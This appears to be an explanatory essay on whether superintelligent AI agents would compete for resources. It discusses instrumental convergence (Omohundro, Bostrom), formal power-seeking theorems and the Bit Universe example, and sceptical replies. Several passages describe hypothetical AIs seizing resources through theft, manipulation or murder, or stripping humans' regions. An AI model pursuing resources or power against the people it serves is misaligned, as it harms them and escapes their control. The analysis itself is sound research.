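# Competition for resources between intelligent agents whose needs and abilities are unknown

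## What "resource", "competition" and "zero-sum" mean

People writing about superintelligence often assume there will be competition for resources. A superintelligence is an agent that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. The usual worry is roughly that such an agent would need matter and energy to pursue its goals, and since the matter and energy within reach are finite and humans need them too, somebody would lose out. The same reasoning extends to several superintelligences facing one another. But nobody knows what such agents would want or be able to do, and people disagree about how much of the worry is justified without that knowledge. Some think almost any goal would lead to competition. Others think nothing can be concluded, or that such agents would want different things or live in different places, or that there would be enough resources for everybody to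 gain.

The arguments rely on a distinction between final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they serve a final goal. If someone loves stamps and takes a job to pay for them, owning stamps is a final goal and earning money is an instrumental one.

"Resource" and "zero-sum" cause more confusion because each has a loose and a strict sense, and the loose senses make the worry about competition seem better founded than it is.

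### A resource is a relation

The word "resource" refers to a function that a thing may perform in attaining some end, not to the thing itself, the economist Erich Zimmermann wrote in a later passage quoted in Bradley's *Resourceship* (2007). His 1933 treatise, *World Resources and Industries*, had attacked the usual picture of resources as stuff, such as coal, water or land. Coal beds, waterfalls and sunlight existed before people did, but on Zimmermann's account they were not yet resources. This "neutral stuff" became resources because of what people wanted and what they were capable of, and both were needed.

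Whether something is a resource depends on both an agent's wants and its abilities. Melles, Sosna and Jehlička (2026) point out in *Resources* that pigs are a vital resource in some communities but mostly inconceivable as one in Muslim societies, where people's wants differ. They also borrow an example from the psychology of perception, in which a rock that a hiker can sit on may be too high for a child who also wants to sit down.

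Zimmermann wrote about humans, but a resource can be defined for any agent as anything whose possession expands what that agent can do towards its goals. The supply of resources therefore has no definite size until the agent is specified. A geologist can estimate how much iron is in the Earth's crust without knowing who wants it, but can't estimate the crust's resources without knowing which agent they are for.

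Crude oil is the standard illustration. Before the oil industry, it had some value, but its uses were tiny. Residents of western Pennsylvania skimmed it off the surface of Oil Creek and sold it as a cure for rheumatism, with one barrel filling more than six hundred medicine bottles. People in Burma, Italy and elsewhere burned a little in lamps. In 1859 Edwin Drake's well near Titusville began to yield 400 gallons a day, when the whole place had previously produced about 10. By the end of 1860, 74 wells in the area were yielding 1,165 barrels a day, and the oil piled up. A resident named Thomas Gale asked "What is it good for?" and listed possible answers in a pamphlet, which Invention & Technology's *Petroleum* describes. The answer that worked was to distil the oil and burn it in lamps. Even then, the trade wanted only part of each barrel. Drake had no use for the gasoline and threw it away,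 according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *History of gasoline*, and it became a valuable fuel only when the automobile arrived in the 1890s.

Uranium is a better example because it shows how rivalry can appear as well as usefulness. The metal had no known use when it was named in 1789. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Uranium Trail Leads to Idaho* reports that potters later found it gave an orange or yellow glaze, photographers tinted prints with it, and a few hundred tons of ore a year met the world's needs. Physicists discovered fission at the end of 1938. The United States then began to build an atomic bomb, and uranium soon disappeared from the glass and ceramics workshops that had used it since the 1840s. *Uranium in glass, glazes, and enamels* dates the restrictions to 1942. In 1943 the maker of Fiesta ware, American crockery with a bright orange-red glaze, obtained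 a licence from the Manhattan District, the army organisation in charge of the bomb. The potters now had a rival for uranium because someone else's abilities had changed, even though their own wants had not.

The company later used depleted uranium, which is what remains after a plant has removed most of the uranium-235, the isotope the bomb-builders wanted. Isotopes of the same element behave alike chemically, so depleted uranium works just as well in a glaze. The company and the bomb-builders had come to want the same metal because of new knowledge, and further knowledge let them use different parts of it.

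Zimmermann's slogan for this idea was "Resources are not, they become", and he liked to quote the economist Wesley Mitchell, who called knowledge the mother of other resources. Something can also stop being a resource. Kerosene replaced whale oil as a source of light (National Energy Technology Laboratory, *Early Innovations in Oil*), which removed one reason for wanting whales. Hill (1990), in *Resources, Resistances, and Economic Growth*, adds that innovation can turn a hindrance into a help.

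Zimmermann's slogan comes from a passage that also grants that nature sets outer limits, and he worried a lot about running down American oil and gas. Bradley, a free-market economist of the Austrian school, thinks Zimmermann was wrong to back away from his own idea here. He argues that economists should treat the supply of any mineral as open-ended, because nobody can know its total quantity or the techniques people will invent for getting at it. That may be sound advice about oil companies over a century or two, but it does not make matter infinite, and Bradley concedes that the laws of thermodynamics apply in their own domain. An agent that could use matter down to the last atom, unlike any oil company so far, might run into the outer limit.

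The history casts doubt on any list humans make today of what a superintelligence with unknown abilities would need. A list of useful substances from 1850 would have left out gasoline and listed uranium only as a dye. But new knowledge has added far more resources than it has removed, and people with nuclear reactors still need water, land and iron.

### Competition, conflict and war

A resource is rival if one agent's use makes it unavailable to another. A steel beam is rival because it can't hold up two bridges at once, but a proof of a theorem isn't, since any number of readers can use it at the same time. A rival resource is scarce if agents together want more of it than there is. Agents are in competition when they want the same scarce resource.

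That definition doesn't depend on behaviour, so two towns that draw on one shrinking river compete for its water even if neither has noticed. They still compete after signing a treaty that divides the water, because each would like more than its share.

Conflict, by contrast, is an outcome that leaves some agents worse off than an available alternative that would have harmed nobody. The two towns are in conflict if they spend years in court and pay lawyers' fees, only to get the shares they could have agreed on at the start. The treaty is not conflict, even though both towns get less water than they want. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word similarly, for cases where agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and uses "miscoordination" for cases where agents share a goal and still fail. War is conflict by means of organised violence.

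So showing that agents will compete does not show that they will go to war. Conflict can also occur without competition. Two agents that want none of the same things may still damage each other out of a mistaken fear of attack.

### Units and utilities

A fixed stock of a resource fixes the total number of units people can hold, but it does not by itself make the game zero-sum, and much of the debate is about why. If two people divide ten crates between them, their holdings always add up to ten, so one more crate for her is one fewer for him.

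In game theory, "zero-sum" describes the players' utilities. A utility is a number that represents how strongly an agent prefers an outcome, scaled so that, when outcomes are uncertain, the agent picks the option with the highest average utility. A game is zero-sum, or constant-sum, if the players' utilities add up to the same total however it ends. A resource can therefore change hands, with its total amount fixed, in a game that isn't zero-sum. Abram Demski gives theft as an example in *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer*, a post on the forum LessWrong: it only transfers property, yet it is often far from zero-sum in the technical sense. For instance, a burglar might take a wedding ring for its gold when the owner would happily have paid twice the price of the gold to keep it. Both would have preferred that payment to the theft, so it would have given their utilities a higher total.

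Demski's main objection is to adding different agents' utilities together. If a utility function *u* describes an agent's preferences, then so does *a·u + b*, for any positive number *a* and any number *b*, so the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. The sum of two agents' utilities therefore depends on which scales one happened to pick, a bit like the sum of a temperature and a height above sea level.

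He shows the consequence with matching pennies, a game in which Alice and Bob each call heads or tails at the same moment. Alice wins if the calls match, and Bob wins if they differ. If the winner scores 1 and the loser 0, the total is always 1. Subtracting one half from every score makes the total always 0. Subtracting 1 from Alice's scores alone does the same. Bob can then only gain and Alice can only lose, which looks unfair, but it is the same game. Multiplying Alice's original scores by 100 makes the total 100 when the calls match and 1 when they differ, so it is no longer constant. Yet nobody's preferences have changed, and neither player has any reason to play differently.

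What does survive rescaling is a shape. Plot every outcome as a point, with Alice's utility along one axis and Bob's along the other. In a two-player zero-sum game the points always lie on a straight line that slopes downwards:

*u*(Bob) = *c* − *k* · *u*(Alice), with *k* greater than 0.

Demski proposes calling such games "completely adversarial", meaning that no possible outcome is a Pareto improvement on any other. (A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.) For two players who can randomise, the two descriptions are equivalent. If the outcomes lay along a bent curve, a coin toss between two of them would give an average off the curve, so either some point on the curve would be better for both players than the coin toss, or the coin toss would be better for both than some point on the curve. The outcomes must therefore lie on a straight line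 if none is to be a Pareto improvement on another.

This condition is strict. In a game that meets it, whatever hurts one player helps the other, so they have nothing to negotiate. The mistake that most bothers Demski is reasoning as if the players were pure enemies when someone calls a situation "zero-sum" but means only that a stock is fixed. He endorses a suggestion from the comments to specify what a situation is zero-sum *in*. For example, politics is zero-sum in seats but not in how well the country fares.

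"Positive-sum" has a worse version of the same defect, because adding a big enough constant makes any total positive. People usually mean that some outcomes are better for everyone than others, or that everyone does better than they would have otherwise. Both meanings are reasonable, but the second needs a baseline. A commenter on Demski's post imagines two people arm-wrestling for a candy bar. The contest is zero-sum if they would otherwise have had to split the bar, positive-sum if they would have had no bar, and negative-sum if they would have had one each.

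Knowing that a game with three or more players is strictly zero-sum reveals little about whether any two of them are opponents or allies. Demski notes that any two-player game can be extended to a three-player zero-sum game. The added player's utility is minus the sum of the other two players' utilities, and those two may be close allies. A world that contains humanity and several superintelligences could therefore be zero-sum as a whole while some of its members have strong reasons to cooperate.

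### Ten crates

Two agents divide five crates of iron and five crates of water between them, leaving none behind. Each agent gets one point of utility for every crate of the kind it wants. In one version, both agents are smiths, who want only iron. In the other, one agent is a smith and the other is a gardener, who wants only water.

| First agent takes | Second agent takes | Crates each | Points, two smiths | Points, smith and gardener |
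|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 iron | 5 water | 5 and 5 | 5 and 0 | 5 and 5 |
| 3 iron, 2 water | 2 iron, 3 water | 5 and 5 | 3 and 2 | 3 and 3 |
| 5 water | 5 iron | 5 and 5 | 0 and 5 | 0 and 0 |

Both versions are constant-sum when measured in crates, but only the smiths' version is constant-sum in points. The smiths' points always add up to five, so each can gain only at the other's expense, and they compete. The smith and the gardener do not compete, because the top row gives each of them everything they want, and the bottom row, where each holds the other's goods, is worse for both. An observer who counted the crates but knew nothing about the agents could not tell which version they were seeing.

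Small changes to the agents can also change whether they compete. If each smith needs only two crates of iron, the same five crates are enough and the smiths no longer compete. Or suppose the smith who faces the gardener wants the iron for making tools and has to quench the hot metal in water. Now he wants some of the gardener's crates, and the two may compete even though their final goals are unrelated. Instrumental convergence is the claim that something like this happens quite generally, so that agents with very different final goals would share instrumental goals such as acquiring resources.

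Competition does not make a game zero-sum either. The two smiths' interests are exactly opposed only if all they can do is divide the iron and each crate is worth as much to them as the last. If they fight on the quay and knock a crate into the harbour, they may end up with two crates each when they could have had two and a half. This conflict shows that they had a common interest in not losing the crate.

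Competition can also be zero-sum without a fixed stock. If each smith cares only about how much more iron he owns than the other, his utility is his own crates minus his rival's. The two utilities then add up to zero however many crates there are, so extra iron cannot make both smiths better off.

Political theorists have long disputed whether power is a relative good of this kind, and *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?* (Read, 2011) surveys the dispute. The international relations scholar Robert Gilpin held that two states may both grow richer, but that one state's gain in power is necessarily another's loss. Thomas Hobbes can be quoted on either side. In *Elements of Law* he treats power as nothing but the excess of one man's strength over another's. In *Leviathan* he defines it as a man's "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good", which is very close to the definition of a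 resource, and Read observes that this definition doesn't require anyone else to lose. Read thinks a theory in which power can grow or shrink for everyone at once describes politics at least as well as a zero-sum theory. A good deal seems to depend on what the power is for. An agent that wants power to hold off a rival has to care about the margin between them, but one that wants it to build a telescope doesn't, unless somebody is likely to take the telescope.

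### Three questions in one

The question of whether superintelligent agents would compete for a fixed supply of resources combines three questions. The first is whether the claim that they would is meaningful. It can be, if it specifies whose resources it is about and which rival thing those agents would run short of. A fixed supply of resources is not a definite quantity unless they are resources for particular agents. The second is whether anyone can know the claim is true while the agents' goals, and the abilities that determine what they can use, remain unknown. The third is whether the agents, if they did compete, would be in a zero-sum game or have something to gain from each other. An answer to one question need not settle the others, so someone could be sure that competition is coming and also think the competitors would have plenty to bargain over.

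## The case that competition can be predicted without knowing the goals

The people most confident that superintelligent agents would compete with humans do not usually claim to know what such agents would want, and they think it hardly matters. An agent that wants to prove theorems and an agent that wants to make paperclips would both do better with more energy and matter, so both would try to get these resources, which humans also need. If this argument is right, people could predict a good deal about which resources a superintelligence would acquire without knowing its goals.

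### Why almost any goal makes resources useful

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the argument its modern form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless someone explicitly counteracted them. One of these drives is to acquire resources.

Omohundro's usual example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. More computing power would let it search more moves, and money would pay for chess books and tutors. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he concludes that this harmless-sounding goal gives the robot a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It could do this without malice, because its utility function counts games of chess and gives no weight to the losses of the bank's customers.

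In a talk about the paper, posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro lists the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). He says that having more of these helps with almost every goal, and that an agent has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. The 2013 version adds that an agent has a reason to acquire resources quickly, because it can then use them for longer and stop others from using them. If others already hold a resource, the agent will be motivated to take it "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Omohundro does not say what would decide between these options. He also expects such agents to look for new ways to use what they already have, such as solar and fusion energy, which would make them less dependent on what belongs to others.

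Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces the argument to a conditional. If extra resources would improve the game of an agent that wants to play chess well, it should try to get more of them. This is hard to dispute, but people can dispute how often the condition holds and whether "try to get more" means taking things that somebody else needs.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University site, also questions the chess example. It objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of positions and moves its programmers defined. Robbing a bank is not a move in that space, good or bad. This seems right about ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro stipulates that his robot wants to win games in the actual world and can work out what its actions there would lead to. The objection therefore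 limits the argument to agents whose goals concern the world at large. A superintelligence would by definition understand the world, but its goals would not necessarily concern all of it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a more general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He begins with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant agent might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom lists three ways to predict what such agents will do. We might know what goal the designers managed to give the agent. We might know that somebody made it by copying a human brain, in which case it may have inherited human motives. Failing both, we can ask what would be useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and expect many intelligent agents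 to pursue that. Bostrom calls this third idea instrumental convergence, and he thinks it becomes more reliable as agents become more intelligent, because they will be better at noticing what is useful to them.

He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that a great many people share the instrumental goal of filling in a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

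Bostrom also argues against expecting a superintelligence to want few resources. People accumulate far more than they need, but much of this is for status, mates and influence, so a mind without these social motives might be content with a computer to run on and perhaps a virtual world. Bostrom thinks this reasoning is mistaken, partly because the value of resources depends on technology. With mature technology, an agent could use matter and free energy for almost any purpose, including faster thinking, backups and defences. Getting more resources would also become easier. Once an agent could build a spacecraft that copies itself from materials it finds on arrival, it could gradually colonise much of the observable universe by building and launching just one.

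The point about technology partly answers the worry that nobody can list what a superintelligence would need. Someone drawing up a list in 1850 would have missed gasoline, but "matter and energy" would have been correct. More specific predictions are less reliable, however. LessWrong's reference page *Instrumental convergence* observes that "acquire resources" is a much safer prediction than "acquire resources by mining them using pickaxes", because a clever agent may well find something better than a pickaxe. Predictions about which matter and whose energy an agent would use are less reliable for the same reason, and these are the ones humans would most like to have.

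When expansion takes little effort, even agents with limited goals have reason to expand, and Bostrom gives two examples. An agent that cares only about a small volume of space, such as its home planet, could still use material from the rest of the cosmos to build computers that work out how best to arrange the planet, and to build ever stronger defences around it. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the agent would continue as long as it had no better use for the resources.

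Both examples assume, as Bostrom says, that the agent gives up almost nothing to get the extra resources. The thousandth recount of the paperclips is also worth almost nothing, so a small drawback would be enough to stop it. If recounting required a fight, even one the agent would probably win, the risk to the paperclips might outweigh the benefit of counting them again. So the argument covers a huge range of goals only by including many agents whose interest in further resources is extremely weak. Such an agent might take over an empty galaxy but be easy to deter from taking an occupied one.

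### Predicting the result without the moves

You can predict that you will lose to a much stronger chess player even though you cannot predict where they will move next. This is the standard reply to the common objection that a superintelligence would be inherently unpredictable, so nothing can be said about it.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article from an online encyclopaedia project, explains why the moves must be unpredictable. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could always predict Deep Blue's moves, you could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers couldn't do that, but they knew it would try to steer the game towards positions in which it had won. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, we become more sure of the final outcome and less sure of the next move as the player improves.

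The chess example refutes the claim that nothing about a superior mind can be predicted, but the prediction depends on knowing the goal. In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, says that he can predict the result of Kasparov's game because he understands Kasparov's goals. His other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a strange city. He can't predict each turn, but he knows where the car will end up because he knows where his friend is trying to go. We couldn't predict outcomes this way for a superintelligence whose goals we didn't know.

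The case depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that we can predict something between an agent's individual moves and the final result, such as that a driver will stop for fuel on a long journey. An example from LessWrong illustrates how this could work. Suppose you land on a distant planet and find a vast structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. You don't know whether the builders made cars or computers, but you can guess that somebody built it on purpose, because moving materials and energy efficiently would help with a very wide range of projects.

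If you watch a strong player at a chess variant without knowing how the game is won, you might predict that she will try to keep her queen. In most variants you'd be right, but in antichess, where the aim is to lose all your pieces, she will try to get rid of it. Her skill makes the prediction more reliable only if the queen is useful for winning. Chess therefore shows that highly capable agents can be predictable, but the claim that resources are useful for most goals needs a separate argument.

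### A universe of regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), who worked on the theory of superintelligent agents at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to provide a mathematical argument in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They were responding both to people who found Omohundro's claims preposterous and to people who found them obvious. They count Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, in the second group. He had speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build computers to search for a proof.

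Their model divides the universe into regions, which could represent places such as the Earth and the asteroid belt. At every step, the agent chooses an action for each region. That action and the region's current state together determine its next state.

The agent also has a pool of resources that it can divide among the regions, but it cannot put the same item in two regions at once. The actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent puts there. An action may use up resources, leave them unchanged or yield new ones. Halting is always available and requires no resources.

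Benson-Tilsen and Soares's notion of a resource is very close to Zimmermann's, and it includes technology as well as matter and energy. A technique for refining ore, for instance, is a resource that gives the agent a new action, turning ore into metal. They can also represent space travel by specifying that the agent's actions in distant regions have no effect until it has obtained and used up whatever the journey requires.

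The agent's goal is a utility function that adds up over the regions:

*U* = *U*₁(state of region 1) + *U*₂(state of region 2) + … + *U*ₙ(state of region *n*)

*U* depends only on the final states. The agent chooses a plan that maximizes *U* among those its resources permit.

An agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term in the sum is the same whatever state the region is in. This is meant to capture a superintelligence that neither likes nor dislikes humans and has no view about how the Earth should be. To test the hope that such an agent would leave the Earth alone, Benson-Tilsen and Soares define several terms. An action is null if it yields no new resources. A "cheap lunch" in a region is a series of actions that never leaves the agent with less than it put in and at some point yields something new. Their example is building solar panels, which takes energy at first but later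 returns it. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start with. A cheap lunch is compatible with a plan for the other regions if the agent can carry it out with resources that the plan leaves spare.

### What the three theorems prove

Suppose an agent has an optimal plan that takes nothing from a region it is indifferent to, and a compatible cheap lunch is available there. The agent could add the lunch to the plan and still do everything it meant to do elsewhere, because the lunch uses only spare resources and the agent gets them back. The region's state may change, but the agent doesn't care about that, so the enlarged plan is exactly as good as the original.

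Theorem 1 follows directly. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with some optimal plan, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region. The theorem requires very little, and the new resources need not even be useful. But its conclusion is also weak, because another optimal plan may leave the region alone, and the model does not determine which of the two the agent would choose.

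Theorem 2 removes the tie by adding a condition. Let *u* be the most value the agent could get from the other regions without taking anything from this one. If a cheap lunch here would provide, in time, the resources for a plan elsewhere that is worth more than *u*, then every optimal plan takes resources from this region. Any plan that takes nothing from the region is worth at most *u* elsewhere, and the region itself contributes the same value either way, so the plan with the lunch has a higher total value.

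Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares a little about the region. Let *Δ* be the difference in value, to the agent, between the best and worst states of the region. If the lunch would make possible a plan elsewhere worth more than *u* + *Δ*, every optimal plan again takes resources from the region. For example, suppose the agent can get 100 points elsewhere without the lunch (*u* = 100), and the state of the region can make a difference of at most 5 points (*Δ* = 5). If the lunch raised the value elsewhere to 110, every optimal plan would take resources from the region, because the agent would gain 10 points elsewhere and lose at most 5 in the region. If the lunch raised it only to 104, the theorem would not apply, and the agent might spare the region.

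Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the theorems are not mathematically difficult and will look trivial to anybody who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorems are still useful because they specify exactly what someone would have to show to predict that an agent will take resources from a place it doesn't care about.

Theorem 2 guarantees only that the agent takes at least one action that yields resources, and picking up a single useful pebble would count. The optimising agent would also take a second pebble if that made a further improvement possible, since a plan that left it on the ground would not be optimal. But it would have no need to take pebbles it couldn't use.

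Taking a resource in this sense also does not always deprive anybody of it. Technology counts as a resource, so copying the contents of a library could be a cheap lunch, even though the readers would still have their books. The theorems do not distinguish this from taking the shelves for firewood. Predicting competition from Theorem 2 requires the further assumptions that the resources are rival and that there is not enough for everyone.

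### Burning bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give an example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. It wants as many 1s as possible, though it may value a 1 more in some regions than in others.

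In a small example, humans live in a region of three bits, which they like to keep at 1 0 1. The agent has a workshop of three bits, which starts at 0 0 0. The agent gets one point for each 1 in the workshop, is indifferent to the human region, and starts with no energy.

If the agent leaves the humans alone, it has to get energy from the workshop. It can burn one bit there and use the energy to turn another into a 1. The third bit is then no help, because burning it would yield energy but leave nothing to spend it on. So the agent gets one point. Burning human bits lets it do better:

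| Human bits burned | Most points the agent can get |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 |

By burning one human bit, the agent can turn one workshop bit into a 1, then burn another workshop bit for the energy to turn the third into a 1. Burning a second human bit adds nothing by itself, but burning all three lets the agent fill the workshop with 1s, so it burns the whole human region. It would do this whether the region contained 1 0 1 or any other pattern, because every pattern yields the same energy.

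In general, the agent burns every bit, or all but one, in a region it is indifferent to, provided that the other regions contain at least as many 0s as that region has bits. With fewer 0s elsewhere, the agent may not need that much energy. If the workshop started as 1 1 0, for example, the agent would need only one unit of energy, which it could get by burning one human bit. It would neither gain nor lose by burning the other two, so some optimal plans would spare them.

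We might hope that humans would be safer if the agent cared about their region. Suppose it gets some number of points for each 1 in the human region and one point for each 1 in the workshop, with everything else unchanged.

| Points for a 1 in the human region | Human region ends as | Workshop ends with | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | X X X | three 1s | 3 |
| ¼ | X X X | three 1s | 3 |
| ¾ | 1 X 1 | two 1s and one X | 3½ |
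| 2 | 1 1 1 | one 1 and two Xs | 7 |

At a quarter of a point, the agent burns the region even though it cares about it, much as in Theorem 3. At three quarters, it keeps the two 1s and burns the 0 between them. At two points, it burns part of its own workshop to improve the human region by the agent's standards. The humans' 1 0 1 doesn't survive in any row. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that an agent of this kind leaves at most one 0 in any region it cares about, and turns the other 0s into 1s or burns them.

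They take this as a warning about agents that care about humans in the wrong way. Human preferences are complicated, and an agent whose preferences are unrelated to them would probably push the world into some extreme state that humans don't like. But agents in the Bit Universe can value only 1s. An agent that valued 1 0 1 enough for its own sake would protect it. The example shows what happens when an agent wants something else from the region, but it can't show how likely that is.

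Its universe is also unusually limited. Bits are the only source of energy, so every bit is either fuel or something to write on, and no discovery can change that. Agents there could not find a use for what a rival leaves behind, as the makers of Fiesta ware did with depleted uranium.

### Dropping the assumptions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model contains only one agent. It treats humans, like rocks, as part of the state of a region, and they can't hurt the agent because it exists outside the universe it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that they can handle other agents only by assuming that their agent can predict what will happen in each region. Waser and Hall had argued earlier that cooperation is also useful for almost any goal, so intelligent machines would tend to behave well. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that their agent would trade with humans only as long as trade brought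 in more than force or other means would. The agent's conduct would therefore depend on how strong the humans were. If they could defend themselves, sabotage what the agent took or refuse to work for it afterwards, taking their resources might use up more than it gained.

Bostrom is more cautious about agents with rivals of similar power than about a lone superintelligence. He notes that an agent that starts late may find that others have already secured everything within reach, and that uncertainty about whether powerful rivals exist complicates the agent's reasons in ways "that we do not currently fully comprehend". Rivals could make an agent grab resources sooner, as Omohundro's point about moving first suggests, or hold back for fear of provoking them. A rival also need not be an opponent. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions that if two AIs had the same goals, the weaker might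 decide to destroy itself and let the stronger take control. Each agent still has a use for resources when others are present, but whether that would set them against each other is a question for models with two agents.

The assumption that utility is a sum over regions matters less, because Theorems 1 and 2 require only that the agent's utility not depend on the region in question, however it depends on the others. Theorem 3 needs restating, with *Δ* as the largest difference the region could make in any circumstances. Suppose a collector wants one living planet to exist somewhere and doesn't care which. How much it values the Earth depends on whether there is life elsewhere, which no sum over regions can express. If the Earth had the only life in the universe, the difference it made would be large for the collector, and the restated theorem would give little reason to expect plunder.

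A more important limitation is that the model's regions affect each other only through the agent's pool of resources. Real regions also affect each other directly, as when smoke drifts from one to another. An agent that doesn't care about a forest may still care about a river that would silt up without it, and so have a reason to leave the forest standing. The agent in the model also judges a plan only by its final state, so the theorems don't cover an agent that objects to stealing even when stealing would lead to a better final state.

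The argument also assumes that holding resources never hurts. This is true in the model, because the agent can leave anything it doesn't need in the pool and lose nothing. Real stockpiles need storing and guarding, and they may attract thieves. Without the assumption, the agent takes a resource only when it is worth more than what the agent would use up or lose by getting and keeping it, so predicting what it will do requires some idea of how much that is. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think the Earth would be well worth taking. A square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, and the average square metre holds perhaps ten times as much chemical energy in living matter. There is far more energy elsewhere, but they point out that the agent could take both. However, whether the Earth is worth taking also depends on how much the agent would use up in the process, which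 depends on abilities that nobody knows and on whether anyone could resist.

An agent that always finds the best plan would also have to be nearly omniscient, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede. Omohundro thinks agents would at least approach this ideal, because inconsistent ones lose out. His talk describes a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes time and energy going in circles. Omohundro expects a system that could redesign itself to remove such weaknesses before anyone exploited them. Bostrom is less convinced, because an agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit its inconsistencies may have little reason to fix them. Even a rather inconsistent agent, though, can see that more energy would help. Benson-Tilsen and Soares claim only that a powerful but imperfect optimiser would probably strip a region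 of its resources if it could work out how, and they offer no way to tell when a particular system could do that.

A harder problem is the condition in Theorem 2 that the extra resources make a better plan possible. The theorem applies to one goal at a time and doesn't establish how many goals meet the condition, so the "almost any" in "almost any goal" is Omohundro's and Bostrom's judgement and is not proved here. The LessWrong page describes convergence as a default with exceptions, such as an agent with a limited task and a built-in penalty for disturbing things, which might take only the minimum it needed. The page suggests calling a strategy convergent if something like 90 per cent of utility functions favour it, but that figure means little without a way to count utility functions. Philosophers, including Thorstad in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, have raised this and related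 difficulties, and some doubt that much can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown.

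## The case that unknown goals leave nothing to predict

Omohundro and Bostrom argue that energy is useful for almost any goal. They may well be right, but that is not enough to predict what an agent with an unknown goal will do. Some sceptics think the claim that "superintelligences would compete for resources" has no definite meaning as long as nobody knows what those agents need or can do. Others accept that it means something but deny that anyone could know it to be true.

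### A sentence with blanks in it

The conceptual objection is that "they would compete for resources" is neither true nor false until we specify what the agents need and what they can do. Those facts explain why the two smiths who shared ten crates competed, while the smith and the gardener with the same crates did not.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that if power is the ability to pursue your own ends effectively, we can't tell what a superintelligence's power would look like without knowing its ends. We would also have no reason to think that its power and humanity's were zero-sum.

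Nathaniel Sharadin adds in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. On one kind of account, an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but whether it does depends on what the act is compared with. If the goal is to build a bridge, a week spent collecting iron makes success more likely than a week spent asleep, but perhaps less likely than a week spent looking for an engineer.

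One reply to the conceptual objection is to make the claim conditional. "If two agents need the same rival thing and there is not enough for both, they compete" is meaningful whoever the agents are. But it is true by definition, so it would hold even if no two agents ever wanted the same thing. We can make it more informative by supposing particular needs and resources. For example, if two agents cool their computers with water from a river, and the river carries less than they want in total, they compete for the water. We still wouldn't know whether a superintelligence would use river water, how much it would want, or whether it would have found a substitute by then.

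The claim can also be unconditional without naming the scarce thing. "There will be some rival thing that both agents want and that is too scarce for both" has a definite meaning, just as we can understand "those two are going to want the same crates" without knowing which crates. It could also be false, as it was for the smith and the gardener. So the conceptual objection shows that anyone who predicts competition should either name the scarce thing or give a reason to think there would be one, but it doesn't show that talk of competition is meaningless. The usual reason is that matter and energy help with nearly everything, which is where the argument about knowledge begins.

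### Useful things that nobody pursues

Gallow thinks Bostrom moves too quickly from the claim that resources would be valuable to have to the claim that many agents would pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow pursue his ends, but he says he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the money is worth less to him than the time it would take to get, and he might fail. An agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to gather resources it doesn't need for the trip, because that would delay the milk.

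Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things, such as power, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" is the further claim that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad thinks that people who worry about power-seeking machines need the third claim but usually argue for the first.

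His example is robbing a bank. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Omohundro's chess robot robs banks only because Omohundro gave it a single goal that doesn't conflict with robbery. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that stories about convergence tend to treat an intelligent agent as a single optimiser with one overriding goal. It argues that having many values helps an intelligence adapt to an unpredictable world.

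Having several goals is not enough to make an agent hold back, however. A robot that wants to win at chess and collect stamps has two uses for the bank's money instead of one. Thorstad holds back because robbing the bank would harm some of the things he values. Nobody knows whether an unknown agent has any values like that.

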